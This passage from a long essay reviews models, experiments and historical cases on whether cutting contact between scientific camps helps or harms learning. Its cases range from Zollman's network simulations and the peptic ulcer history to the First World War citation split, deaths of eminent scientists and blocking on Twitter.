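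Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether there had been much research on bacteria for Palmer to stop. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before his study. Four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. The string "acid" appeared in 145 of the papers.

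By their account, the bacterial theory had run into problems long before, because early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria and others couldn't reproduce their results. Surgeons cut the vagus nerve to reduce stomach acid, and this seemed to treat ulcers. Ulcers also became so common among soldiers in the Second World War that many doctors blamed stress. By the 1940s some thought several causes acted together, so their choice was not much like one between two slot machines.

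The search covered one database and one language, and it can't show why the theory had declined before 1943. It is still good evidence that Palmer was not the main reason. Radomski and colleagues also point out that more people examine a mistake when it is widely read. Freedberg and Barron had warned in 1940 about the kind of stain that Palmer used, and he cited them. Simulated researchers in the bandit model can only add reported results to their own. They can't notice that somebody used the wrong stain, so the model leaves out criticism, one of the main benefits of contact.

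Some of the trouble after 1954 came from too little contact. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success. He could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. A sparser network would have helped him only if it had included someone willing to look at his patients.

Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example. Scientists seldom abandon a good theory all at once because of one misleading result. Usually some keep defending it, and the field has a controversy instead of a premature consensus. This leaves the Zollman effect without a clear historical case, but doesn't refute it.

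### Other ways to keep a theory alive

The cycle helps because someone keeps testing B until further results outweigh the unlucky ones. Zollman calls this transient diversity, a period in which a community keeps testing several theories before settling on one. A community can also get transient diversity without cutting ties.

Stubborn researchers are another. In 2010 Zollman published a version of the model in which beliefs differ in strength. Each researcher starts as if she had already seen α successes and β failures with a treatment, so she expects it to work a fraction α/(α + β) of the time. After *s* successes in *n* trials, she expects

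(α + s)/(α + β + n).

Two researchers might both expect B to work 60% of the time, one with α = 3 and β = 2 and the other with α = 300 and β = 200. They then hear of a trial in which B worked for two of ten patients. The first now expects a 33% success rate and gives up on B, while the second expects 59% and keeps testing it.

When Zollman gave his researchers very strong starting beliefs, complete networks did best. The researchers no longer gave up on a theory too early, and they were so stubborn that they needed all the data they could get. Stubborn researchers in a cycle often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

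Researchers can also test a theory they don't believe in. Rosenstock and colleagues discuss a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which eight researchers usually choose the option that has done better so far but sometimes try the other one. Cycles got better results than complete networks when the researchers tried the other option 5% of the time, but worse results when they tried it 35% of the time. A community whose members explore that often therefore gains nothing from cutting ties. But each researcher would prefer that somebody else explore, because she can learn from their failures without having any of her own. A funder can get round this by paying a few people to work on unpopular theories.

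Moderate distrust can have the same effect. In *Diversity, Trust and Conformity* (2022), Fazelpour and Steel simulated communities of two social groups. Neither group had any special knowledge or skill, but members trusted their own group more than the other. A moderate amount of this distrust improved the community's results. According to an essay on idealized models for the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, a philosophy blog series, this happens because information spreads more slowly, so an error is less likely to convince everyone.

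For example, a doctor with a credence of 0.8 in B hears of a trial with two successes and eight failures. If she gives the result full weight, her credence drops to 0.26 and she stops using B. If she gives it half weight because it comes from the other group, her credence drops to 0.54 and she keeps using B. She would discount good results from that group just as much.

The distrust here has a different source than in O'Connor and Weatherall's model, although the two findings look like opposites. In their model, people trust each other less as their beliefs move apart, and that distrust adds to the disagreement. In Fazelpour and Steel's, trust depends on which group someone belongs to, and both groups contain a mixture of views, at least at the start. If each group held a single view, distrusting the other group would be much the same as distrusting people who disagree.

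Fazelpour and Steel also modelled conformity. People tend to go along with members of their own group, and the presence of outsiders weakens the pressure to conform. In this model, a mixed community did better because its members were freer to act on their own evidence, without anyone having to discount others' data. By the same reasoning, a schism that sorts people by background would increase the pressure to conform within each camp.

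Mild confirmation bias has much the same effect as mild distrust. If researchers are more likely to take in results that fit their beliefs, those who favour B miss some of its bad runs and keep testing it. In simulations, groups with a moderate bias often learn better than groups with none, but a stronger bias leaves groups permanently polarised.

None of this makes bias or distrust good policy. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer remedies that let everyone use all the data, such as more exploration or requiring more evidence before researchers drop a theory. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared the effects of network density, community size, the strength of people's initial beliefs, learning methods, and weak ties. They found that cutting ties was only one of several ways to avoid settling on a bad theory too soon, and that greater accuracy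 often took a lot of resources, so the alternatives have drawbacks too. But a community can stop funding an unpopular project more easily than it can undo a schism.

### When only one side stops listening

Disengagement is often one-sided, as when a large camp stops reading a small one whose members still read everything the large camp publishes. Wu (2022), in *Epistemic advantage on the margin*, simulated a dominant group that ignored or devalued what a marginalised group reported, while the marginalised group listened to everyone. The marginalised group ended up with better beliefs than the dominant group.

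The ignored group does better than the dominant group because it has more data, but that doesn't explain why it can also do better than it would have done in a community where everyone listened. To see why it can, suppose everyone starts with a credence of 0.6 in B, which works 60% of the time. The table shows three possible first rounds. The first two columns give each camp's successes minus its failures.

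| Large camp's results | Small camp's results | Everyone's credence if all share | Large camp's credence if it ignores the small one | Small camp's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −6 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| −4 | +6 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| −6 | +2 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The small camp has seen all the results, so after one round it always has the credence that full sharing would have given it. In the top row, full sharing would have made everyone give up B. Here the large camp hasn't heard about the small camp's bad luck, so it goes on testing B in later rounds. If the large camp has two more rounds like its first, the small camp's credence returns to 0.6 and the small camp takes up B again.

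In the middle row, the large camp gets unlucky results. The small camp's results would have corrected them, but the large camp ignores those results, goes back to A and gets no more evidence about B. The small camp keeps testing B and will probably find out that it is better. In the bottom row, both camps give up B, as they would have with full sharing.

The small camp gains when the large one doesn't hear its misleading results. In the middle row, the small camp loses some evidence, because with full sharing the large camp would have kept testing B and reporting its results. But the small camp can still learn from its own tests. The large camp shares the gain in the top row, but in the middle row it is left with the wrong answer. In her contribution to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Wu gives the same explanation in general terms. The dominant group misses what the others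 have found, so it explores unpromising theories for longer, and the marginalised group learns from that exploration.

This advantage is only in knowledge, and ignoring people is an injustice to them whatever they learn from it. In the middle row, most of the community is wrong and will stay wrong. The people who are right may get no credit, and in a small field the people ignoring them may also decide who gets hired.

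A researcher who is banned from posting on a forum but can still read it is in the same position as the small camp. If the forum is private and the ban shuts her out completely, she loses access to the others' data and therefore loses the small camp's advantage. A company that reads academic journals but keeps its own results secret puts itself in the small camp's position.

### Keeping out an unreliable source

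So far the misleading results have come from honest researchers who were unlucky, and bad luck averages out over time. A biased source is more dangerous because it keeps misleading people in the same direction for as long as they listen to it.

Suppose a doctor learns about B from two honest colleagues and from a company that sells A. In an average round, each colleague reports six successes and four failures, so together they add four to B's balance of successes over failures. The company reports on 30 patients and always claims 12 successes and 18 failures, which subtracts six. On average, the balance falls by two each round and the doctor's odds that B is better shrink by a factor of 2.25, so more data makes her more certain of the wrong answer.

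The doctor doesn't have to ignore the company completely. If she counts each of its patients as less than two thirds of a patient, the evidence will favor the truth on balance and she will eventually reach it. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, a permanently biased agent could keep a community from the truth unless the others had some way to discount its evidence. Well-connected networks did better than sparse ones, presumably because each doctor had more honest results to weigh against the false ones. Cutting ties at random would have removed some of that protection.

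The doctors therefore need a way to distinguish the company from a colleague with an unpopular theory. If they trust sources that agree with them, whether they are misled depends on which side the company is on. A camp that favours A would trust the company, which also says A is better, and discount an honest critic who reports that B is better. They avoid this if they judge sources by their record, as under O'Connor and Weatherall's rule of doubting anyone whose results keep differing from other people's. Even a camp that wants A to be better would then trust the critic and doubt the company.

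Judging results by how plausible they look, as Holman and Bruner's doctors do, is somewhere between the two. It works well against crude exaggeration. But plausibility depends on what the listener already believes, so a confident listener may treat an honest but surprising result as fraud. Reports that antibiotics cured ulcers would have looked implausible to anyone sure that acid caused the disease.

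Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The emergent basis of expert trust*, ask how a community comes to recognise its experts. They use the model by Barrett and colleagues, in which people learn by trial and error whom to consult, so trust depends on a source's record.

### Conditions that decide the outcome

Temporary separation is much safer than permanent separation, and a community can arrange it on purpose. In the Event Horizon Telescope project, four teams made images of the same black hole without contact, each with its own method, and compared them only when they had finished. One team's mistake could not spread to the others, so their agreement was better evidence. The teams knew when they would meet again, but rival camps seldom do, and several of the mechanisms that help at first can become permanent. In Zollman's simulations, strong beliefs and few ties each helped on their own,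 but together they kept the community divided.

The right length of separation depends on how hard the problem is, which researchers usually can't tell in advance. A question may be harder than it looks. Suppose drug B is worse than drug A, but B combined with a third drug is better than either. A community that compared A and B efficiently would correctly conclude that A is better, drop B, and never discover the combination. It would gain from a small camp that kept working on B long after the comparison seemed to be over.

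What still passes between the camps also matters. Hallgren and colleagues argue that network models need "pluralist" agents, who keep separate predictions for each theory and track how well each is doing, whereas "monist" agents have only one set of estimates. In one of their simulations, 16 pluralists saw 80 rounds of evidence for phlogiston before the evidence changed to favour oxygen. They were uncertain for a period, then changed theory. A monist in that position only adjusts its estimates, with no sign that it has changed its explanation.

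In another simulation, four researchers saw the new evidence clearly and 20 saw only faint signs of it. When they told each other which theory they favoured, the 20 came to favour oxygen. When they didn't, the 20 failed to switch within 600 rounds. The 20 changed more slowly when the researchers shared only what each theory predicted than when they didn't communicate. So if two camps exchange technical results but never say what they now think of each other's theories, one may still change its mind without the other following.

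More contact helped in these simulations. Support for oxygen spread fastest through a complete network, more slowly through two clusters joined by seven ties, and slowest through a cycle. But this doesn't count against the Zollman effect, which arises because people who give up on a theory stop testing it. As Hallgren and colleagues point out, both theories stayed available throughout the simulations and nobody chose which experiments to run.

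The reliability of the excluded source is hardest to judge in the cases where separation might help. If B really works 50.1% of the time, a source who reports 49.9% has reversed the answer, but it would take about 250,000 patients for an error that small to reach even two standard errors. An honest critic and a slightly biased one would therefore have almost identical records on the question, and a camp that trusted one and blocked the other would have to be relying on something other than those records.

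## Experiments and historical accidents that cut contact

Camps that stop talking to each other usually differ from those that keep talking in other ways too, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of losing contact. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding who may see whose work. Historians and economists look for events that cut researchers off for reasons unrelated to their ideas, such as a war or an early death.

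### Two laboratory results that disagree

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*, tested whether people invent more when they can see everything their colleagues do. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 University of Montpellier students worked at computers, using six active ingredients to try to cure an imaginary virus. The best cures required two intermediate discoveries, A and B. The students were in groups of six. In fully connected groups, everyone could see everyone else's solutions throughout. The other groups worked in three pairs and swapped members twice, according to the review *Collective minds*.

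Arizona State University's *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that 58% of the partly connected participants found the most complex cures, while none of the fully connected ones did. It is unclear whether these are shares of people or of groups. The 144 students would make 24 groups of six, so 58% could mean seven groups out of 12. If so, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 220 tries.

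Derex told Arizona State University that people in fully connected groups copied whoever was doing well, which quickly reduced the variety of solutions. Suppose a group's first success is equally likely to lead towards solution A or solution B. If all six people in a group copy that success, they all end up with the same solution and nobody looks for the other. If they work in three separate pairs and each pair follows its own first success, there is a three in four chance that both solutions are pursued. Swapping members between pairs can then bring together a person who knows A and a person who knows B.

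The swaps matter as much as the separation, because without them A and B could have stayed in different pairs permanently. Derex and Boyd did not test that case. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review that covers animals, humans and machines, cites modelling in which a moderate number of ties works best, because too many reduce the variety of solutions and too few prevent people from combining them. It suggests that hunter-gatherer camps with occasional exchange may benefit in the same way. The BaYaka use 32 medicinal plants, but no individual in the cited study knew all of them.

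Winter Mason and Duncan Watts got the opposite result in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012). In 256 web-based experiments, groups of 16 people searched a map for oil, and each person could see where three others had drilled and what they had found. Every network had the same number of ties, but news of a good site could reach everyone in fewer steps in some networks than in others. Groups did better on average when news travelled quickly, even though Mason and Watts had chosen a kind of map that earlier work suggested would favour slow networks.

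The tasks may explain much of the difference. Someone who copies a good drilling site benefits at once and can keep searching nearby. A second site adds nothing to the first, so the group loses little if nobody knows about both. In the virus task, a group that knew only A could not make the best cure, however quickly everyone had learned A. Research includes both kinds of problem. Choosing between two established ulcer treatments is more like searching for oil. Fisher's work was more like combining A and B, because he reconciled Mendel's ideas with the measurement of continuous traits.

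The experiments also differed in what they varied and measured. Mason and Watts rearranged ties but kept their number fixed, while Derex and Boyd changed how many people each participant could see at a time and moved people around. Mason and Watts compared average success, whereas the main result of Derex and Boyd's virus task concerned the most complex cures.

Whether a change in contact looks good or bad can depend on which outcome a researcher measures. In the model in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, adding ties always led to higher levels of development but steadily reduced the number of innovations, and the average payoff was highest at a medium density of ties. The model doesn't fully reconcile the two experiments, because the less connected groups reached the highest level in the virus task.

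Both experiments left out most of what makes research disputes hard. The computer scored each attempt, so nobody had to judge whether a colleague's result was real, and participants had no reputations or jobs at stake.

### When scientists lost the enemy's journals

The First World War cut contact on a far larger scale, dividing scientists into an Allied camp, led by Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied the effects of this split in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, 14 of them Nobel laureates in science, publicly defended their country's military actions. The split continued after the war, when Allied scientists founded an International Research Council that kept Central scientists out of its associations and meetings until June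 1926.

Iaria and colleagues used arrival stamps in Harvard's library to measure how long journals took to cross the Atlantic. Before the First World War, a leading German chemistry journal, the *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie*, arrived about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s still about 100. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27. Germany had sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912, but the organisers invited none in 1920 or 1924. The organisers of the Solvay physics conferences invited only one German in those years, Albert Einstein. He might have served as a broker between the two sides, but he declined in 1924 because they had invited none of his German colleagues.

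Iaria and colleagues then examined the references in 35,126 papers from 160 journals. After 1914, the share of references to recent enemy research fell by 0.22 relative to the share for research from the author's own country. The shares for home, allied and enemy research add up to about one, so the estimates imply that the enemy share itself fell by about 0.12, or a little under half. Iaria and colleagues report a decline of about 85%, which overstates the fall in the enemy share because their measure also counts any rise in the home share. Their method gives a decline of 131% for the most cited 1% of research, although a share can't fall by more than 100%. Papers from neutral countries showed no similar fall.

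Scientists went on citing enemy papers from before the war about as often as one would expect, so Iaria and colleagues conclude that most didn't know about the newer work, rather than knowing about it and refusing to cite it. In Nguyen's terms, this was more a bubble than an echo chamber. But citations can't show whether a scientist was unable to get a German journal or chose not to read it.

The camps' research also became less similar. Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles using a method that recognises related words, such as "manifold" and "topology". Similarity to enemy titles fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to home titles. They note that this could have been good or bad for science, since two camps pursuing different research might have discovered more between them.

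The study separated the loss of foreign research from the war's other effects by comparing fields that had depended on enemy research to different degrees. Of American biochemists' prewar references to top research, 32% were to work from the enemy camp, mostly German, compared with 6% for American biologists. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, so if losing German research did harm, biochemists should have suffered more.

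In simplified form, the comparison is

output = β₁ · (reliance on enemy research × after 1914) + β₂ · (reliance on allied research × after 1914) + scientist + year + other controls

The "scientist" term accounts for some people always publishing more, and the "year" term accounts for disruption that affected everyone equally. β₁ measures how much more output fell after 1914 among scientists who had relied on top enemy research than among those who had relied on top research from home. β₂ measures the same difference for scientists who had relied on top research from allied countries.

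The data covered 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. After 1914, American biochemists published about 0.15 fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison with biologists, a fall of 33%. Italian physicists had relied on research from enemy countries more than almost any other scientists, and their output fell by an estimated 55% compared with a field that used only top research from home. Scientists who had relied on the most cited 1% of research from enemy countries lost about twice as much output as those who had relied to the same extent on the top 3%.

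The quality of the work seems to have fallen too. In fields like American biochemistry, a scientist's yearly chance of publishing work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination fell by an estimated 0.001. That equals the entire prewar chance in fields that relied on foreign research, though only 234 scientists in the data had ever published such a paper. Scientists who had relied on enemy research also introduced fewer new words in their titles, a rough measure of new concepts, and later American patents used their new words less. So although the camps grew apart, the scientists who lost the most access did not become more inventive.

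Iaria and colleagues tested whether other effects of the war could explain their result. It held when they excluded chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, when they controlled for each country's death rates, and when they controlled for yearly changes specific to each field in each camp. They checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at unusual rates. In the United States, where there was no fighting, output in the affected fields had been rising before 1914 and then fell sharply.

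Scientists who had relied on allied countries' research seemed to lose about half as much output, but this estimate could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups in the main comparison for the top 1% of research could also be due to chance (p = 0.14). The year term would absorb any gain that the split gave every scientist equally, so the study can't show whether separation had some general benefit. Papers, nominations and new words measure how productive scientists were, not how often they were right.

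Citations to enemy research began to recover after 1919, but the output of scientists who had relied on that research still had not caught up by 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

### When a leading scientist dies

Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim in American biomedical research. It identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61.

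Azoulay and colleagues first had to decide who belonged to a dead scientist's field without relying on who cited or worked with whom, since the death might change both. They started with papers from the five years before the death that listed the scientist as last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. For each of these, an algorithm in the PubMed database found other papers on similar subjects, mainly by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts. It found 72 for one paper on yeast by Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003. They treated each set of papers as a separate subfield, for a total of 3,076. By the time of the death, the average subfield contained about 76 papers, so these were small communities.

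They compared each subfield with others whose leading scientist was still alive. Each comparison subfield started from a paper published in the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and citations, and had a leader of similar age. The two sets had followed similar paths until the deaths.

After a death, papers by the scientist's former co-authors fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The outsiders' gain was less than one extra paper a year in a typical subfield, but it kept growing, and after about five years it made up for the co-authors' decline. Their additional papers were also unusually influential:

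| How often other papers eventually cited the work | Change in outsiders' papers after the death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows are small enough to be due to chance. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and established rivals contributed much less. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, but they drew on more recent ideas and mostly cited work from outside it. Their papers generally did not overturn what the dead scientist had found.

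Part of the fall among co-authors may reflect a move to other subjects. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* cites an earlier finding that collaborators' overall publication rates fell by only 5% to 8% after an eminent scientist died. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the samples differ.

### How a dominant figure keeps others out

Few of these scientists had the power to block newcomers directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, and only three edited journals.

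Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous figure. The number of papers by outsiders rose by about 13% after the death of a scientist with more citations than the group's median. It rose by only 4% after the death of a less cited scientist, and that smaller rise could be due to chance. If this explanation is right, a famous scientist can narrow the range of ideas in a field without banning anybody. Records of rejected papers or blocked accounts would not show this, because the people with different ideas never tried to enter.

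The scientist's friends may matter more as gatekeepers. In the subfields of the more eminent scientists, outsiders' papers rose by about 14% when few or none of the scientist's former co-authors had recently sat on NIH panels, but showed no sign of a rise when more of them had. Growth was also weaker in subfields where the same people kept co-writing papers, though that difference could be due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues warn that these comparisons show only correlations, since fields with powerful insiders may differ in other ways.

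The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere and were not simply a net gain for science. Subfields grew most where the dead scientist's own work had been losing momentum. The same scientist may have helped the field earlier, and Azoulay and colleagues suggest that a young field may benefit from a leader who keeps people working on shared assumptions. They measure influence by citations, which don't show whether the work is right.

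### Shared authors and replication

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, have a better measure of accuracy but weaker evidence about causes. They checked published claims that a drug increases or decreases a gene's activity against a large set of experiments that robots carried out. The experiments covered 51,292 of these claims.

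A claim counted as replicated if the robots found an effect in the same direction. About half would replicate by chance, and 55.6% of the published claims did. The rate was higher when Danchev and colleagues counted only drug effects that were consistent across the robots' experiments. Among these, claims from a single paper replicated 19% more often than expected by chance, and the best-supported claims, with about seven papers each, replicated 45.5% more often.

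Claims were also more likely to replicate when the papers supporting them shared fewer authors or methods. Danchev and colleagues examined 2,493 claims that had support from several papers, and scored the overlap in those papers' authors, methods and references from 0 for the most overlapping to 1 for the most independent. For authors, the odds of replication were 6.3 times as high at 1 as at 0 (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 9.8), and the ratio for methods was about the same. An increase of that size would raise a 40% chance of replication to 81%.

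Danchev and colleagues also measured centralisation, which is high when a few authors write most of the papers on a claim. In one of their examples, a small group had written most of the ten supporting papers, while in another, researchers had contributed fairly equally to the six papers. Claims from the more centralised communities were less likely to replicate. One possible reason is that prominent people bias the group, as they did in a network experiment on estimation that Danchev and colleagues cite, where their influence made the group's average answer less accurate.

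Papers with shared authors agreed with each other more often, even though claims that depended on them were less reliable. Two papers on the same claim agreed about the direction of the effect 98.9% of the time when they had an author in common, and 88.9% of the time when they didn't. A reader who took agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore have trusted the less reliable communities more.

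No experiment or accident assigned these claims to independent or overlapping teams, so the difference may have other causes. A strong, obvious drug effect may attract many separate laboratories and also be easy for a robot to confirm, while an obscure one may interest only the group that first reported it. The robot tests are also an imperfect check, because they used particular cells and doses, and a claim that fails there may still hold elsewhere.

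Two teams can be independent in this study's sense, sharing no authors and using different methods, and still read all of each other's publications. A field therefore does not need a schism to have independent teams.

### Losing evidence and losing a gatekeeper

The war and the deaths seem to have had opposite effects because they took away different things. The war deprived scientists of new results from thousands of people, including the best in their fields. A death ended one laboratory's output, but anyone could still read its earlier papers. The death also removed someone outsiders had been reluctant to challenge. The outsiders' success after a death is therefore no evidence that a community would benefit from reading less.

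The evidence from deaths also doesn't offer much support for blocking. In a small field, the people able to block someone are usually the more powerful ones, and their target is often a critic with less standing. Blocking then leaves the dominant figure in place and removes somebody who might have brought in new ideas. The deaths are more like a leader's departure, though people who leave voluntarily choose when to go and may take colleagues with them. Even when a leader does leave, the NIH comparison suggests that little may change if the leader's friends still decide who gets funded.

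A schism can involve both kinds of loss. A small camp that sets up its own journal and finds its own funder escapes the old gatekeepers, as an outsider does after a death. If it also stops reading its opponents' work, it is in the same position as the American biochemists. In principle, the two camps could make separate decisions about jobs and money but leave all their results open to everyone. Derex and Boyd's pairs did something similar by working apart and then mixing, but none of these studies tested such an arrangement among real researchers.

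Applying the biomedical result to a very small community is also risky, because there may be few potential newcomers. In 2015 American medical schools and academic medical centres had more than 200,000 faculty members, many of them able to move into a neighbouring subfield when it opened up. A specialty of 20 people with unusual training may have no such neighbours. If it loses a leading figure who is also its best source of new results, there could be no one to take over that work.

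## What blocking and banning do online

Online, a researcher can choose to cut off a critic in seconds, whereas the war and the deaths separated scientists against their will. The online tools for cutting someone off have different effects. When Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024) studied blocking on Twitter (now X) in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, a block hid each person's posts from the other and stopped the blocked person from following or contacting the blocker. A mute only hides someone's posts from the person who mutes them.

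| Tool | What the person using it loses | What the other person loses | What onlookers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfollow | Regular sight of the other's posts | Some of their audience | Anything the unfollower would have passed on |
| Mute | Sight of the other's posts and replies | An answer, without knowing why | The muter's side of the exchange |
| Block | The same as with a mute | Sight of the blocker's posts, and any way to reply | The whole exchange |
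| Shared blocklist | Contact with everyone on the list, including strangers | Contact with every subscriber at once | Many exchanges |
| Ban by an author from their own posts | The critic's comments on those posts | The right to comment there | Criticism next to the post it concerns |
| Ban from a whole forum | The critic's future comments | The right to comment or vote anywhere on the forum | All the critic's future comments there |

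A single block removes only one tie, but if 500 people read a mistaken post whose author has blocked the one person who noticed the mistake, all 500 miss the correction. They usually can't tell that anything is missing. If the author mutes the critic instead, the criticism stays visible but the author never answers it, so readers may wrongly conclude that the author has no answer.

Shared blocklists extend one person's judgement to many others. In PLOS's *The Value of 3 Degrees of Separation on Twitter*, the scientist Hilda Bastian describes a list used during Gamergate, an online conflict with a lot of harassment of women. It reportedly blocked 9,000 accounts to catch several hundred serious harassers, so over 90% of the people on it were probably not serious harassers.

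### Models of unfollowing

*Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (Sasahara, Chen and colleagues, 2019) simulates a social network in which people can change both their opinions and whom they follow. In the basic set-up, 100 users each have an opinion between −1 and 1 and follow four others on average. In each step, one user looks at the ten latest messages from the people she follows. Her opinion moves towards the average of the messages that are close enough to it, as in the bounded-confidence models described earlier. She may also unfollow someone who posted or reposted a message too far from her opinion, and follow someone else instead.

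Suppose a user's opinion is 0.1, she accepts messages less than 0.4 away, and she sees messages at 0.2, 0.4 and −0.4. The first two average 0.3, so if she moves halfway towards them, her opinion becomes 0.2. The third message is too distant, so she may unfollow the person who sent it. That person might have an opinion of −0.1, which she would have accepted, and have only passed on somebody else's post. This unfollowing rule can therefore remove brokers for carrying messages between camps, even when their own views are moderate.

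When users changed their opinions but never unfollowed anyone, opinions could still split into groups after a long time, but the network kept its shape. Unfollowing without any change of opinion brought like-minded users together very slowly. When both processes were fairly strong, separate, uniform groups formed about ten times faster than when either was weak. How users picked new people to follow made little difference to the final groups, even if they picked at random, but the groups formed more than twice as fast when like-minded users were recommended.

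Sasahara and colleagues compared the model with a network of 18,470 Twitter users who had shared political posts before the 2010 American elections. They stopped the simulation once it was as divided as the real network, so its match on that measure is no evidence for the model. But the simulation also reproduced the real network's share of closed triangles, in which a message can reach someone both directly and through a third person. If left running, the simulation would eventually have cut every tie between people who disagreed, while the real network still had some of these ties.

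The model also forces users to replace everyone they unfollow, whereas real researchers can follow fewer people. This difference matters in a small community. If 20 researchers all follow each other, none of them can unfollow anyone in the model because there is nobody new to follow. Sasahara and colleagues left out a few simulations for a similar reason. A group had become smaller than the number of people one of its members followed, so that member always had to follow some outsiders.

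In the model, users have opinions but give no reasons for them. Kataoka, Euzenat and Hasebe (2026) added reasons in *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers*. Their users have an opinion on whether a city should build a tram line, and also hold beliefs such as "if the city builds trams, taxes will rise". They listen only to people whose opinions and beliefs are both close to their own. In one version, they also adjust their opinions to fit their beliefs, and their beliefs to fit their opinions, using a shared ranking of which outcomes are good.

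Kataoka and colleagues define an echo chamber as a connected group that sends at least half its ties to its own members, and whose members agree almost exactly and never grow further apart while the group lasts. Their definition does not include distrust of outsiders, which defines an echo chamber for Nguyen.

| What users exchange | Average number of opinion echo chambers (share of users in them) | Average number of belief echo chambers (share of users in them) |
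|---|---|---|
| Opinions only | 1.71 (97%) | – |
| Beliefs only | – | 1.91 (71%) |
| Both | 2.59 (86%) | 2.41 (67%) |
| Both, and they keep them consistent | 1.97 (19%) | 2.85 (70%) |

Exchanging reasons as well as opinions produced more echo chambers, but this is partly because users then had two grounds for ignoring someone instead of one. The fall from 86% to 19% is more surprising. When users had to keep their opinions consistent with their beliefs, few ended up in a group that met the test for opinions. Opinions in a group must match to within 0.00001 to pass, so small differences in users' reasons may have been enough to fail it. These figures date from November 2026 and replace those in a paper from earlier that year, after Kataoka and colleagues found a mistake in their analysis code. They had reported that keeping opinions and beliefs consistent increased the number of opinion echo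 chambers, but the corrected results don't support this.

Like the basic bounded-confidence models, these two models contain no evidence, so unfollowing someone can't deprive anybody of a useful result, as it can in the bandit model. The unfollowing models show how quickly a community can sort itself into camps, but not whether its ideas get worse. Sasahara and colleagues cite an experiment by Joshua Becker and colleagues in which people in politically uniform groups became more accurate after exchanging information.

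### Experiments on political users

Martel and colleagues tested how readily people block political opponents. They created human-looking Twitter accounts with profiles that favoured the Democrats or the Republicans, and used them to share posts from matching news outlets and follow randomly assigned users. In the first experiment, with about 2,000 users, people were 12 times as likely to block an account from the other party as one from their own. The gap was 5.7 percentage points, which implies that about 6% blocked an opponent and 0.5% an ally. In the second, with about 4,000 users, people were about four times as likely to block an opponent as a neutral account. But over 90% of users in each experiment blocked nobody.

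In a follow-up survey, people said one of their main reasons for blocking an account was that they didn't want to see anything it posted. This would make blocking more a way to filter what they read than a punishment, although the blocked person loses access either way.

Two other experiments tested what happens when people hear more from opponents or less from allies. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid Democrats and Republicans to spend a month following an automated Twitter account that shared messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, or by an estimated 0.60 points among those who followed the instructions fully. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change could be due to chance.

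The choice of messages may explain part of this reaction. Bail and colleagues noted that the people whose messages they shared tend to be more polarised than ordinary voters, and that ordinary people might have been more persuasive (Los Angeles Times, 2018). *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (2022) contrasts the result with a two-month Facebook experiment in which people saw news from outlets on the other side and became less hostile to the other party.

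Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with 23,377 participants in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For three months around the 2020 American election, Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feeds of randomly chosen participants. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

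This had no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including hostility to the other party, extreme views and belief in false claims. The study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. Bail and colleagues' more cautious estimate for Republicans, about 0.11 standard deviations, is just below that limit, so the two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

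The treatment also changed feeds less than one might expect. Posts from opponents increased only modestly, and most of the replacement posts came from sources on neither side. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the typical Facebook user saw. Participants also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

### What applies to researchers

The political experiments suggest that more contact with opponents doesn't by itself bring people closer, and that it matters who the opponents are. This probably applies to researchers too. Someone who knows a rival camp only through its angriest members online may learn little by hearing more from them.

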